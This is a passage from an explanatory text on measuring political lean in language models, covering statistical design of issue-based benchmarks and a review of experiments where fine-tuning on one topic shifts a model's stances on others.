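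A reasonable compromise is to collect candidate issues from at least two sources, merge duplicates, group the issues by topic and draw a random sample from each topic. The designers should finalize the list before they see any model's answers. Otherwise they could keep removing issues until the result looked right to them.

### Wording, weights and new issues

A balanced list of issues can still contain slanted questions. "Should the government protect unborn children?" and "Should the government control women's bodies?" could both be used to ask about banning abortion, but they invite different answers. Designers can describe each policy in plain terms that both sides would accept and include a reversed version of each question.

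The weight given to each issue depends on what the score is for. Suppose a model scores -0.40 on the economy, +0.10 on immigration and -0.10 on religion. Weighting the issues equally gives an overall score of -0.13, which describes the model's stance across politics. To describe the answers that users typically receive, the issues can be weighted by how often users ask about them. If 70 percent of users' political questions concern the economy, 20 percent immigration and 10 percent religion, the overall score is -0.27. Only the companies have complete data on use, and the mix of questions probably changes around elections.

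Very unequal weights also make a score less precise. If the weights add up to 1, a list is about as informative as 1 / (sum of the squared weights) equally weighted issues. When one issue gets half the weight and 99 others share the rest equally, the 100 issues are about as informative as four equally weighted ones.

Lists of issues also need updating. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues can add new motions by rerunning the program that collects them. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) describes a method in which survey participants write down issues that matter to them. GPT-4 turns their answers into survey topics after checking the five most similar existing topics to avoid duplicates. Later participants rate how important these topics are. The program increasingly shows topics that earlier participants rated highly, while still trying out topics with few ratings. This finds important issues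 quickly, but the list over-represents popular ones unless the designers correct for it.

Replacing issues on the list can be mistaken for a change in the model. Suppose last year's model scored -0.20 on the old list and this year's scores -0.10 on the new one. If last year's model scores -0.11 on the new list, nearly all of the apparent move to the right came from changing the list. Researchers have to run this check before a company withdraws the older model. Keeping some issues unchanged provides a second check.

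### Many prompts on a few issues

More prompts make a score more precise, but new prompts on the same issues help much less than prompts on new issues. A simple model of the answers explains why:

answer = model mean + issue effect + noise

The model mean is the average stance score the language model would get across all the issues of interest. The issue effect is how far the model's typical answer on one issue differs from that mean. Noise is everything that varies between answers on the same issue, including wording and random word choice. Lauderdale and his co-authors divide people's answers in a similar way, into the part that a person's other views predict, the part that is unusual but stable, and the part that changes when a survey repeats the question.

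With I issues and n prompts on each, the variance of the estimated mean is:

(issue variance) / I + (noise variance) / (I × n)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true mean. More prompts per issue reduce only the noise term. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 for the issue effects and 0.6 for the noise, so the variances are 0.09 and 0.36. These are the standard errors for four ways of using 1,500 prompts:

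| Issues | Prompts per issue | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 150 | 0.096 |
| 150 | 10 | 0.029 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.017 |

For ten issues, the variance is 0.09/10 + 0.36/1,500 = 0.00924, so the standard error is 0.096. Nearly all of that variance comes from the choice of issues. With unlimited prompts on the same ten issues, the standard error would still be 0.095, and with only 15 prompts per issue it would be 0.107.

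Treating all 1,500 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.017 however many issues they cover, because the calculation ignores which answers share an issue. For a model that scores -0.10, the resulting 95 percent confidence interval is -0.13 to -0.07, which looks like a clear left lean. The correct interval for ten issues is about -0.32 to +0.12, so the data don't establish a lean in either direction. With so few issues, the interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. The correct interval for 150 issues is -0.16 to -0.04.

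Political scientists have the same problem when they experiment on a single topic. Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, used data from an experiment on how people respond to learning a party's position on a policy. With 1,000 participants and one randomly chosen policy, the usual 95 percent interval was only about 55 percent as wide as it needed to be and would contain the typical effect across policies 72 percent of the time. With 3,000 participants, it would do so only 51 percent of the time, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the effect for that one policy, which may be unusual.

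### Clustered errors

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the answers on one issue are. It is the issue variance divided by the total variance, here 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2. The design effect then shows how much the grouping of answers increases the variance of the mean:

design effect = 1 + (n - 1) × intraclass correlation

If answers about the same issue have an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect with 150 prompts per issue is 30.8, so 1,500 answers provide about as much information as 49 independent ones. With 10 prompts per issue, the design effect is 2.8, and the same number of answers provides about as much information as 536 independent ones.

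The analyst does not need to know the two variances beforehand. If every issue has the same number of prompts, the analyst can average the answers on each issue, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of issues. This gives the simplest version of a clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related answers. Answers to two opposite versions of an item belong in the same cluster, as do answers to its translations.

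In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended clustered standard errors for tests of language models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 from the usual formula. On a mathematics test that repeats the same questions in many languages, it was nearly twice what the usual formula gave. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library that does such calculations using the model's score on each item instead of its total.

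Miller also warns against setting a model's randomness to zero to reduce noise. In his example of true-or-false questions, this triples the variance between questions because it turns slight preferences into fixed answers. Repeating prompts at the normal setting reduces the noise without changing the behaviour being measured.

### Why each issue still needs several prompts

One prompt on each of 1,500 issues gives the most precise average in the table but very little information about any single issue. The standard error for one issue is 0.6/√10, or 0.19, with ten prompts and 0.05 with 150. A study of the overall lean should therefore use more issues, while a study that reports each issue separately needs more prompts on each.

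Research on voters shows that asking several questions can measure preferences much better than asking one. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) challenged the view that most voters have incoherent and unstable preferences, arguing that much of the instability comes from errors in single survey questions. When they averaged many questions on the same broad area, such as the government's role in the economy, voters' measured preferences became much more stable, and the stability increased with the number of questions. The averages also explained how people voted in presidential elections much better than single questions did.

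*Measurement error when surveying issue positions* found that, on average, 76 percent of the variance in answers to its issue questions reflected real differences between people, and most of the rest was random error. If the errors are independent, averaging four such questions about the same attitude would raise that share to about 93 percent.

These results support using several items per topic, but they don't justify averaging all topics into one score. Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged questions within an area. Averaging a model's answers across health care and policing would also reduce noise, but it would hide any real difference between its stances on the two.

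### When the list is the whole population

The standard error should include the issue variance only if the issues represent a larger set. If a journalist wants to know only how a model answers the 107 proposals in the Swedish study, those proposals are the whole population of interest, and the standard error contains only the noise term. In the example, that term is 0.6/√1,500, or 0.015, whether there are 10 issues or 150.

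*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes the same distinction for AI tests in general, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. The report also notes that dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions gives intervals that are too wide for a fixed set.

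In an intermediate case, researchers randomly choose 150 issues from a list of 212 and want to estimate the average for the full list. Because they have tested most of the list, they can multiply the issue term by the untested share, 62/212, which lowers the standard error from 0.029 to 0.020.

Handpicked lists of issues, which include most political quizzes, are the hardest to interpret. They are not random samples, so no formula can show how much the choice of issues moved the score. Researchers can report the error for the fixed list and limit their claims to that list. If they want to say that a model "leans left" in general, they should at least also report the larger error and explain that it assumes the issues are typical.

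### Errors that more issues don't reduce

The formula so far assumes that noise differs from answer to answer. But if every prompt uses the same template, any slant in that template affects all the issues, and adding issues won't cancel it. The same is true of a judge model. To account for both, the variance needs two more terms:

(template variance) / (number of templates) + (judge variance) / (number of judges)

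Suppose templates and judges each have a standard deviation of 0.1. Including this variation raises the standard error for 150 issues from 0.029 to 0.144 with one template and one judge, or to 0.072 with ten templates and three judges. Even using thousands of issues would reduce the error only slightly without more templates or judges.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated such effects from real data. In its applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small, so the corrected ones were about two to three times as large. In the safety test, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average, and prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut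 the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. A design 120 times as expensive as the original would reduce it by only another 5 percent.

The small effect of wording may not carry over to politics, since the studies of questionnaires found that wording could greatly change a model's measured stance. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which source of error is largest before spending the main budget. But the pilot needs enough variety to give a precise estimate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) used simulated data with only three judge models to estimate how much judges differed in severity, and got 0.077 with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

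### Comparing two models

A comparison of two models should use the same issues for both, because much of the error from the choice of issues then cancels out. If both models are to the right of their usual positions on gun control by a similar amount, including that issue hardly affects the difference between them.

Suppose two models each answer 150 prompts on ten issues, with the same variances as before. If the prompts cover different issues for each model, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.136. If they cover the same issues and the models' issue effects have a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.048. A difference of 0.12 would be statistically significant only in the second case. A high correlation is plausible, given how similar the models in *IssueBench* were.

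The analyst calculates the paired error by subtracting one model's score from the other's on every issue and finding the clustered standard error of these differences. Miller recommends reporting the average difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores. In his example, pairing reduces the variance by one third when the correlation is 0.5, but his formula gives a reduction of one half.

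The models should also be tested with the same templates, answer limit and judge. Pairing cancels any bias the judge applies equally to all models, but not a preference for one model's style.

### Testing many issues at once

If a model has no lean on any of 212 issues, a researcher who tests each issue at the usual 5 percent level should still expect about 11 false positives. If a report highlights only the statistically significant results, all of them could be false positives.

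The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. An issue then counts as showing a lean only if a result at least as extreme would occur by chance less than 0.024 percent of the time. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real leans.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is usually better for a long list of issues. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported issues. The researcher ranks the issues from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no lean. With 212 issues, the issue at rank k passes if its p-value is at most 0.05 × k/212. The researcher reports the last issue in the ranking that passes and every issue before it. If that gives 40 issues, at most about two should be false alarms on average.

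A hierarchical model, which Clifford and Rainey recommend for studies with many topics, estimates all the issues together. It moves each issue's score towards the overall mean, and moves it further when the issue has fewer prompts. With ten prompts per issue and the variances used here, a score keeps about 71 percent of its distance from the mean. If the mean is -0.10, a raw score of -0.60 becomes -0.46. This reduces the risk that an issue stands out in a report only because of noise.

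A statistically significant lean can be too small to matter. With 1,000 prompts on an issue, a score of 0.04 could be significant even though few users would notice it. Researchers should decide in advance how large a lean must be for them to report it as a finding.

### What a benchmark report should state

Common standards for reporting are still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought public comments on a first draft of such practices until March 2026. For a political benchmark, readers need the following to recompute the scores:

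- the full issue list, with its source, date, selection rule and the reasons for any exclusions
- the exact items and templates, and which answer counts as left or right in which country
- the version of the model, the date of the test, any standing instructions, the randomness setting and the answer limit
- one row per answer, identifying the issue, template and repetition, with the full text and its label
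- separate labels for neutral answers, refusals, blank answers and answers that the length limit cut off
- the judge model, its instructions and its agreement with human labels on each topic
- the weight of each issue and the formula for the overall score
- the number of issues as well as the number of prompts, and the standard deviations between and within issues
- the sources of error that each interval covers

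*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, computes its uncertainty intervals by resampling its 225 scenarios 2,000 times. It states that the intervals cover uncertainty from the choice of scenarios but not from the wording of prompts, so a different wording might move a score outside its interval.

To stop developers from training their models on the test, researchers can keep some prompts private and still publish the number of left, neutral, right and refused answers on each issue. With those counts, readers can change how much each issue weighs, switch which answers count as left or right on a disputed issue, treat neutral answers differently and recalculate the clustered standard error. They can't check the prompts' wording or the judge's labels until researchers retire and publish the private prompts.

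## Experiments that train a model on one topic

Companies often fine-tune a language model on a few hundred examples from one topic, such as finance or workplace policy. Several experiments have found that this can also change the model's stance on topics that don't appear in the examples. This is a cross-topic effect, meaning a change in stance on one topic caused by training or prompting on another. A company that tests only the trained topic can miss much of how the training changed the model's stances.

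To detect whether a stance spreads from one topic to another, researchers have to keep some topics out of the training data. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, had a different aim and fine-tuned three models to hold one of five positions, from progressive left to conservative right, using politicians' statements on 65 topics along with manifestos and bills. The training changed the models' politics a lot, and explicit instructions to adopt an ideology added little. But the models had seen partisan material on so many topics that the results can't show whether any stance spread this way.

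### Six topics, left and right

Chen and colleagues introduced the basic design in 2024. They started with OpinionQA's survey questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 wrote similar questions until there were about 1,000 per topic, and the researchers discarded any that closely resembled an existing one. GPT-4 then answered each of the roughly 6,000 questions twice, once from a left-leaning position and once from a right-leaning one, in under 100 words and without naming a political side.

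The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on one side of one topic at a time, producing twelve versions of each model, and tested every version on all six topics. Before training, they removed any question that GPT-3.5 classified as relevant to one of the other five topics, but they kept these questions in the tests. GPT-4 labelled the answers as left, neutral or right. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of three people (kappa between 0.70 and 0.73), but less well on neutral answers than on partisan ones.

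The results form a shift matrix, a table with a row for each topic the model was trained on and a column for each topic it was tested on. The entries here are the shifts in Llama-2's stance score after right-wing training, calculated from the published shares of left and right answers. Positive numbers are shifts to the right.

| Trained on | Guns | Economy | Gender | Immigration | Race | Science |
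|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Economy | 0.54 | 1.54 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 0.09 |
| Immigration | -0.20 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.64 | -0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| Science | 0.46 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| *Score before training* | -0.06 | -0.66 | -0.78 | -0.02 | -0.83 | 0.00 |

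On average, right-wing training moved Llama-2 by 1.03 points on the topic it covered and by 0.54 points on the others. The effect on the other topics varied. Training on guns moved the model as far on economics as on guns, but not at all on immigration or science. Training on immigration moved it slightly to the left on guns.

The size of a shift depended heavily on where the model started. Llama-2 started far to the left on economics, gender and race, and its stance on these three moved most when it was trained on a different topic. On immigration, where it started near zero, right-wing training on another topic never moved it by more than 0.24 points. The main effect of right-wing training may therefore have been to remove an existing left lean.

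Training on one topic can also create a lean on another. After left-wing training on any of the other five topics, Llama-2's score on immigration fell from -0.02 to between -0.74 and -0.82. GPT-3.5 changed more than Llama-2 after right-wing training. It scored below zero on all six topics before training, but versions trained on right-wing answers about guns, economics, immigration or race scored between +0.16 and +0.84 on every topic they had not been trained on.

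The wording of the test probably enlarged these shifts. The prompt told the model to give an answer that "reflects a distinct political ideology" and to state its position clearly. It listed a neutral perspective as an option, but even before training, Llama-2 gave neutral answers to only 0.1 percent of the questions on economics and 4 percent of those on race. A small change in the model's tendencies could therefore turn a left-wing answer into a right-wing one, as in a forced-choice questionnaire. The prompt also let the model discuss a political issue "of your choice", so some answers may have been about a different issue from the one in the question. The shifts are good evidence of which side these models take when told to take one, but they may greatly overstate the change in ordinary conversation.

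### How much training it takes

To see how much data the effect requires, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2 on smaller sets of answers about gender. With 100 left-wing examples, the model's score fell almost to -1 on economics and race and to about -0.7 on immigration. Adding 400 more examples changed little. Training on 100 right-wing examples moved the model sharply to the right on economics and race but hardly at all on immigration.

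They also mixed 1,000 partisan answers about gender with the 52,000 general-purpose examples in the Alpaca dataset. The model's stance on other topics still shifted substantially, although only about 2 percent of the mixture was partisan. The number of partisan answers may matter as well as their share, so a mixture of 20 partisan answers and 1,000 neutral ones might have no effect even though the share is the same. Training on Alpaca alone moved Llama-2 somewhat to the left, so the mixtures should be compared with a model trained only on Alpaca, not with the original model.

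GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so the models might only have learned phrases that GPT-4 associates with one side. To check this, the researchers gave the trained models the Political Compass Test. Left-wing training on any topic moved the models towards the libertarian left, and right-wing training moved them towards the authoritarian right. Kamal and colleagues found that neutral training can change scores on this test, but that doesn't explain why the two kinds of training had opposite effects.

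The check was less convincing for Llama-2 when another judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, classified the answers to the same propositions. Right-wing training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89 points, but Llama-2 by only 0.03 to 0.34. Left-wing training moved Llama-2 by 0.52 to 0.71 points. The evidence that right-wing training on one topic shifts answers on others is much stronger for GPT-3.5 than for Llama-2.

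### Data that look harmless

The answers in that experiment were openly opinionated. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether milder material has a similar effect in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They had a Claude model answer 200 technical economics questions in three ways, drawing on right-leaning economics, left-leaning economics or both. For example, the right-leaning answer about the best things to tax stresses the economic cost of taxing capital, while the left-leaning one stresses that capital income is concentrated among the rich. The answers are dry and factually defensible, and they name no parties or politicians.

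The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and tested it on unrelated subjects, including criminal justice, health, the environment and relationships. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Training on right-leaning economics lowered the average score by 0.186, and training on left-leaning economics raised it by 0.168. On the scale from -1 to +1, which is twice as long and runs in the opposite direction, these shifts are equivalent to about +0.37 and -0.34. They are smaller than most of the shifts in the 2024 experiment, but the training data were milder and the test prompts didn't tell the model to choose an ideology.

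Material that a company might use had nearly as much effect. Training on 62 business and finance questions moved the model by -0.135 or +0.131, depending on which side the answers favoured. Training on about 50 pieces of workplace advice that emphasised equity and structural causes of problems moved it by +0.152.

One training set contained 100 short questions about musical taste. In one version, the answers expressed a preference for country music, and in the other, for pop, indie and hip-hop. Training on the country version moved GPT-4.1 to the right by an average of 0.22 points across ten unrelated categories, and training on the other moved it to the left by 0.15. On a German voting guide, the model's answers were closest to the Greens' positions before training. After training on the country version, they were closest to those of the AfD, the most right-wing party in the German parliament.

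Human-written text had a similar but smaller effect. Graham and colleagues collected explanatory questions and answers published by American think tanks. Material from conservative and libertarian organisations moved the model by -0.07, and material from progressive organisations moved it by +0.11. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on text written by a language model. The result is weaker evidence that training on one topic changes a model's stance on others, because the progressive set covered gun policy and immigration as well as economics.

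### What balanced training changes

Kamal and colleagues' results showed why partisan training needs a neutral comparison. The balanced answers about economics come close to one, because they cover the same questions as the partisan answers in a similar style. The table shows the models' scores after training on several tests. For GPT-4.1's written answers, this score is the starting score plus the average shift across ten categories.

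| Test | Before | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, written answers (0 right, 1 left) | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1, share of left-wing choices | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1, OpinionQA (positive is closer to Democrats) | +0.047 | +0.008 | +0.034 | +0.072 |
| GPT-4.1, Political Compass, economic axis | -8.4 | -4.0 | -3.5 | -10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, Political Compass, social axis | -8.1 | -6.6 | -5.7 | -9.5 |
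| Gemma 3 12B, written answers (0 right, 1 left) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Balanced training moved the models to the right on every test. On the Political Compass and in Gemma's written answers, it moved them further right than right-leaning training did. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics still has right-wing implications compared with GPT-4.1's starting position. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to be balanced, since they started on the left and in every row the balanced version moved towards the midpoint of the scale without crossing it.

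Comparing the right-leaning version with the original model overstates the effect of the right-leaning content. In GPT-4.1's written answers, the right-leaning version was 0.20 points to the right of the original but only 0.15 points to the right of the balanced version. The left-leaning effect is larger when measured against the balanced version, at 0.25 points instead of 0.20. In Gemma's written answers, right-leaning training produced no more rightward movement than balanced training. When Gemma chose between fixed answers, however, the share of left-wing choices fell by 0.18 after right-leaning training and by 0.07 after balanced training. Left-leaning training put the models to the left of the balanced version on every test, so the evidence of spread to other topics is more consistent for left-leaning economics than for right-leaning economics.

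More worryingly, training raised the model's average extremity score on prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing answers. The score was 0.14 before training, 0.40 after training on right-leaning economics and 0.29 after training on balanced economics. More than half of the larger increase therefore occurred even without one-sided content, perhaps because the training weakened the model's habit of challenging such prompts.

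The second row of the table comes from a test with no judge model. GPT-4.1 chose between a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each of 159 questions, and the researchers counted its choices. Initially, they always listed the right-wing answer first and found a shift of 0.38 after right-leaning training. When they used both orders, the shift fell to 0.27, because the training had also made the model more likely to choose whichever answer came first. The fixed order had inflated the shift by about 40 percent.

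The scores for written answers depend only slightly on the judge. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same texts, their results for each model and subject correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ones. However, the shift was larger after left-leaning training by GPT-4o's scores and after right-leaning training by Claude's, so this experiment can't show which side spreads more easily.

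Adding an equal number of ordinary assistant examples, mostly about programming and everyday tasks, reduced the spread to other subjects. The left-leaning version's average shift on those subjects fell from +0.20 to +0.10 but remained statistically significant in all ten categories. The right-leaning version's shift fell from -0.20 to -0.02 and remained significant in only two. In the 2024 experiment, a large shift remained even when general examples outnumbered partisan ones by 50 to 1. That training set had five times as many partisan examples, their politics were more obvious, and the test prompt instructed the model to express an ideology. Any of these differences could explain why adding general examples was less effective there.

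### Putting the examples in the prompt

Graham and colleagues also tested whether a developer could predict the effect without training a model. They put five of the economics examples in GPT-4.1's prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. On new economics questions, this prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did.

On other subjects, five left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model by an average of +0.15, compared with +0.20 for fine-tuning. Five right-leaning examples moved it by only -0.01, compared with -0.21 for fine-tuning, and on criminal justice they moved it to the left. The researchers recommend such prompts as a way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will push a model, since prompting takes little compute. That worked for the left-leaning economics data, but a developer who relied on it for the right-leaning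 data would have expected almost no effect outside economics.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, since the trained model learned from 200 examples and the prompt contained five. With 50 or 100 examples in the prompt, the gap might be smaller.

### Sports teams

If musical taste can change a model's politics, a favourite sports team might too. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans (2024)* found that the more conservative an American football team's supporters were, the more ChatGPT's refusals to a declared fan of that team resembled its refusals to a declared conservative, although the correlation was only moderate.

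Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite teams, one on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states and the other on 99 naming teams from the South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both versions then rated, from 0 to 9, their support for nine things, including abortion, gun rights and the two main parties.

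The prediction failed. Both versions answered differently from the original model, but their answers were similar to each other and moved in no clear partisan direction. For example, both gave answers that were more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. The two sets of teams may not have been very distinct, since several Southern states are also on the coast.

The answers also became less certain. On eight of the nine questions, the original model gave a single number a probability above 95 percent, whereas the trained versions spread theirs over several numbers. When Terry asked the trained versions to explain some of their more unusual ratings, they sometimes contradicted the rating or wrote nonsense. Terry suggests that training on direct answers to questions about favourites may have taught the models to express opinions or made them less coherent, and neither change would favour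 one party.

Differences between this experiment and the music experiment could explain why their results seem to conflict. The sports answers were only names, while many of the music answers expressed values. For instance, the country-music answers express a preference for traditional songs and clean lyrics, which reveals more about a person's outlook than a team's name does. The models and tests were also different, and nine questions are too few to detect a small average shift. Researchers could test whether the values matter by training one model on only the names of country artists and another on the full answers.

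### Neurons shared between topics

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the models. They studied neurons, the small units whose output numbers (activations) combine to produce a model's text. They trained a left-wing and a right-wing version of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the six topics and partisan answers from the 2024 experiment.

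For each topic, the researchers ran the left-wing and right-wing versions of the model on the same text and recorded every neuron's activation at each step of the answer. They scored each neuron by squaring the difference in its activation between the two versions, averaging over all the steps and taking the square root. They then selected roughly the 5 percent of neurons with the highest scores for each topic.

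The researchers called the neurons on all six lists "general" political neurons. These made up about 4.35 percent of all neurons, so nearly nine-tenths of each list was the same for every topic. They called the rest of each list, about 0.65 percent of all neurons, "topic-specific". That name is misleading, because a neuron on five of the six lists would still count as specific to each of those five topics.

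This large overlap doesn't prove that the general neurons are political. The score measures the absolute difference in activation, so a neuron whose activations are always large and variable could get onto every list. Comparing two versions trained on the same side, but with the examples in a different order, would show how many of these neurons differ for reasons unrelated to politics.

Zhang and colleagues tested the neurons' influence more directly with activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while the second model generates text. When they copied only the general neurons' activations from a right-wing version into the original model, its answers moved to the right on all six topics. When they copied the topic-specific neurons' activations instead, the answers changed mainly on the corresponding topic. This second result would be hard to explain if most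 of the topic-specific neurons were shared by five topics.

Patching is better evidence than the overlap because it changes the model's answers. But the general set was almost seven times as large as a topic-specific one, so patching it might have had a broader effect just because of its size. A fair comparison would patch an equally large set of random neurons. The researchers describe such a comparison for their next experiment, but not for this one.

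That experiment froze the general neurons during right-wing training, so the training could not change how those neurons affected the rest of the model. The shifts on other topics became smaller in all four models, while the shift on the trained topic remained. Freezing the same number of random neurons usually made little difference. But considerable shifts on other topics persisted, so a stance can't spread only through the frozen neurons.

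The judge and the prompt also weaken these measurements. The judge, GPT-4o mini, could label answers only as left or right. If patching made a left-wing model more balanced, each balanced answer that the judge labelled right-wing would count as a full move from -1 to +1. The prompt told the models to write from "a leaning perspective" and to make sure the evaluator could recognise it. The freezing results are less affected because the frozen and ordinary versions were tested with the same judge and prompt, but those experiments also need repeating with a neutral label and ordinary questions.

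### Competing explanations

These experiments suggest at least five reasons why a score might change on a topic outside the training data. Each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping topics | The stance changes mainly on test questions that touch the trained topic | Remove those questions from the test |
| General effects of training | Left-wing, right-wing and balanced training have similar effects | Train another model on equally many balanced examples |
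| Partisan style | The wording changes, but the positions do not | Rewrite the training answers in another tone; count choices between fixed answers |
| Inferred persona | The model adopts the views of the kind of person who would give the training answers | Train on answers that suggest somebody with mixed views |
| Shared political features | Blocking the same internal features reduces the spread from every topic | Freeze or patch them, and compare with random ones |

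Overlap almost certainly explains some of the 2024 results. Zhang and colleagues print one of the questions about crime, which is whether the criminal justice system treats black people less fairly than white people. Chen and colleagues would have removed such a question before training a model on crime, but they kept it when testing a model trained on race. If that model changes its answer, the matrix records a shift on crime even though the question is about race. Overlap can't explain the music results, since taste in songs has no obvious connection with criminal justice or health.

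The general effects of training explain the sports result well, since both versions changed in much the same way. They also explain part of the rightward shift after training on right-leaning economics, because training on balanced economics produced some of it too. They can't explain why training on left-wing and right-wing answers to the same questions moves a model in opposite directions.

A learned style is harder to rule out. The judge in the 2026 experiment had instructions to treat a preference for free markets or an emphasis on individual responsibility as right-wing. If a model learned to discuss everything in terms of incentives and efficiency, the judge could rate its answers about health or relationships as more right-wing even if its recommendations stayed the same.

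Graham and colleagues tested the influence of tone by rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's usual conversational style while keeping their arguments. After right-leaning training, the average shift in written answers shrank from -0.20 to -0.13. But when the model had to choose between fixed answers, the shift grew, with the share of left-wing choices falling by 0.37 instead of 0.27. Tone therefore affects how political a written answer looks, but it doesn't fully explain the shift. The researchers also tested the models on hobbies and practical skills, where the average shift was at most 0.05 points, which suggests that the models hadn't simply learned to sound partisan on every subject.

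A persona is the character a model adopts when it answers. Training answers may contain clues about who would write them, and the simplest way for a model to reproduce those answers may be to become more like that person in general. The model would then also adopt views that such a person is likely to hold on untrained topics, much as people guess a stranger's politics from a few opinions.

The best evidence that a model takes on the views of a kind of person comes from training data that aren't clearly left or right. Graham and colleagues trained a model on 149 answers in the voice of a classical-music snob. The model moved right by 0.19 points on relationships, but left by 0.08 on the environment and by 0.10 on politics outside the West. A conservative-minded professor could plausibly hold this mix of views, whereas a single left-right setting would have moved every topic in the same direction.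 This interpretation is still partly guesswork, because the researchers described the persona after seeing the results. A stronger test would have independent people read the training answers and predict the writer's views on ten other issues before anyone trains the model.

Some results fit an explanation based on shared features better. After right-leaning economics training, GPT-4.1 also chose "right" over "left", "clockwise" over "counterclockwise" and "starboard" over "port" more often in questions about physical directions. It made these choices about 54 percent of the time, up from 47 percent, and the share fell to about 41 percent after left-leaning training. Free-market views give no particular reason to prefer these directions, so the training seems to have strengthened associations with the word "right" itself, although the training answers don't discuss political sides.

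The persona and shared-feature explanations may be compatible, since a persona describes the model's behaviour and shared neurons describe a mechanism that could produce it. Zhang and colleagues identified neurons that affect a model's politics when patched into it before the Political Compass Test, but this doesn't show whether the neurons represent a general left-right direction, a type of person or a way of writing. To distinguish these, researchers could freeze the neurons during training on the classical-music answers. Freezing them should weaken the whole mixed pattern of shifts if they represent the persona, but shouldn't prevent it if they represent a left-right direction.

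A persuasive experiment would combine several of these controls. It would train left-wing, right-wing and balanced versions on the same questions, remove overlapping questions from both the test and the training data, and collect both ordinary written answers and choices with the options shown in both orders. It would also repeat each training run several times. The uncertainty intervals that Graham and colleagues report for Gemma reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs, because each interval comes from a single run. A difference as small as the one between the written answers of Gemma's right-leaning and balanced versions could therefore disappear with retraining.

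## Calculating cross-topic effects

A study that trains a language model on each of six topics and tests it on all six produces 36 shifts in stance for each political side. Researchers usually reduce these to one or two numbers, and whether a stance seems to have spread at all can depend on which numbers they choose.

### From scores to a shift matrix

Each cell of a shift matrix comes from a subtraction:

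shift(s, t) = score on topic t after training on topic s - score on topic t before training

The result is the on-topic shift if s and t are the same topic, and an off-topic shift otherwise. The formula also works for prompting if the first score comes from a model with examples of topic s in its prompt.

Suppose a model starts at -0.40 on the economy, -0.10 on immigration and +0.10 on religion. After training on right-wing answers about the economy, it scores +0.40, +0.20 and -0.10. The shifts are +0.80, +0.30 and -0.20, which form the first row of this invented matrix:

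| Trained on | Economy | Immigration | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | +0.80 | +0.30 | -0.20 |
| Immigration | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Religion | +0.30 | -0.30 | +0.50 |

The signed off-topic mean is the average of the off-topic shifts in a row. For the economy row, it is (0.30 - 0.20) / 2 = 0.05. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared off-topic shift, which for the same row is √((0.09 + 0.04) / 2) = 0.25. Dividing either number by the on-topic shift gives a ratio of off-topic to on-topic effects.

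| Trained on | On-topic shift | Signed off-topic mean | Root mean square | Mean / on-topic | Root mean square / on-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | +0.80 | +0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
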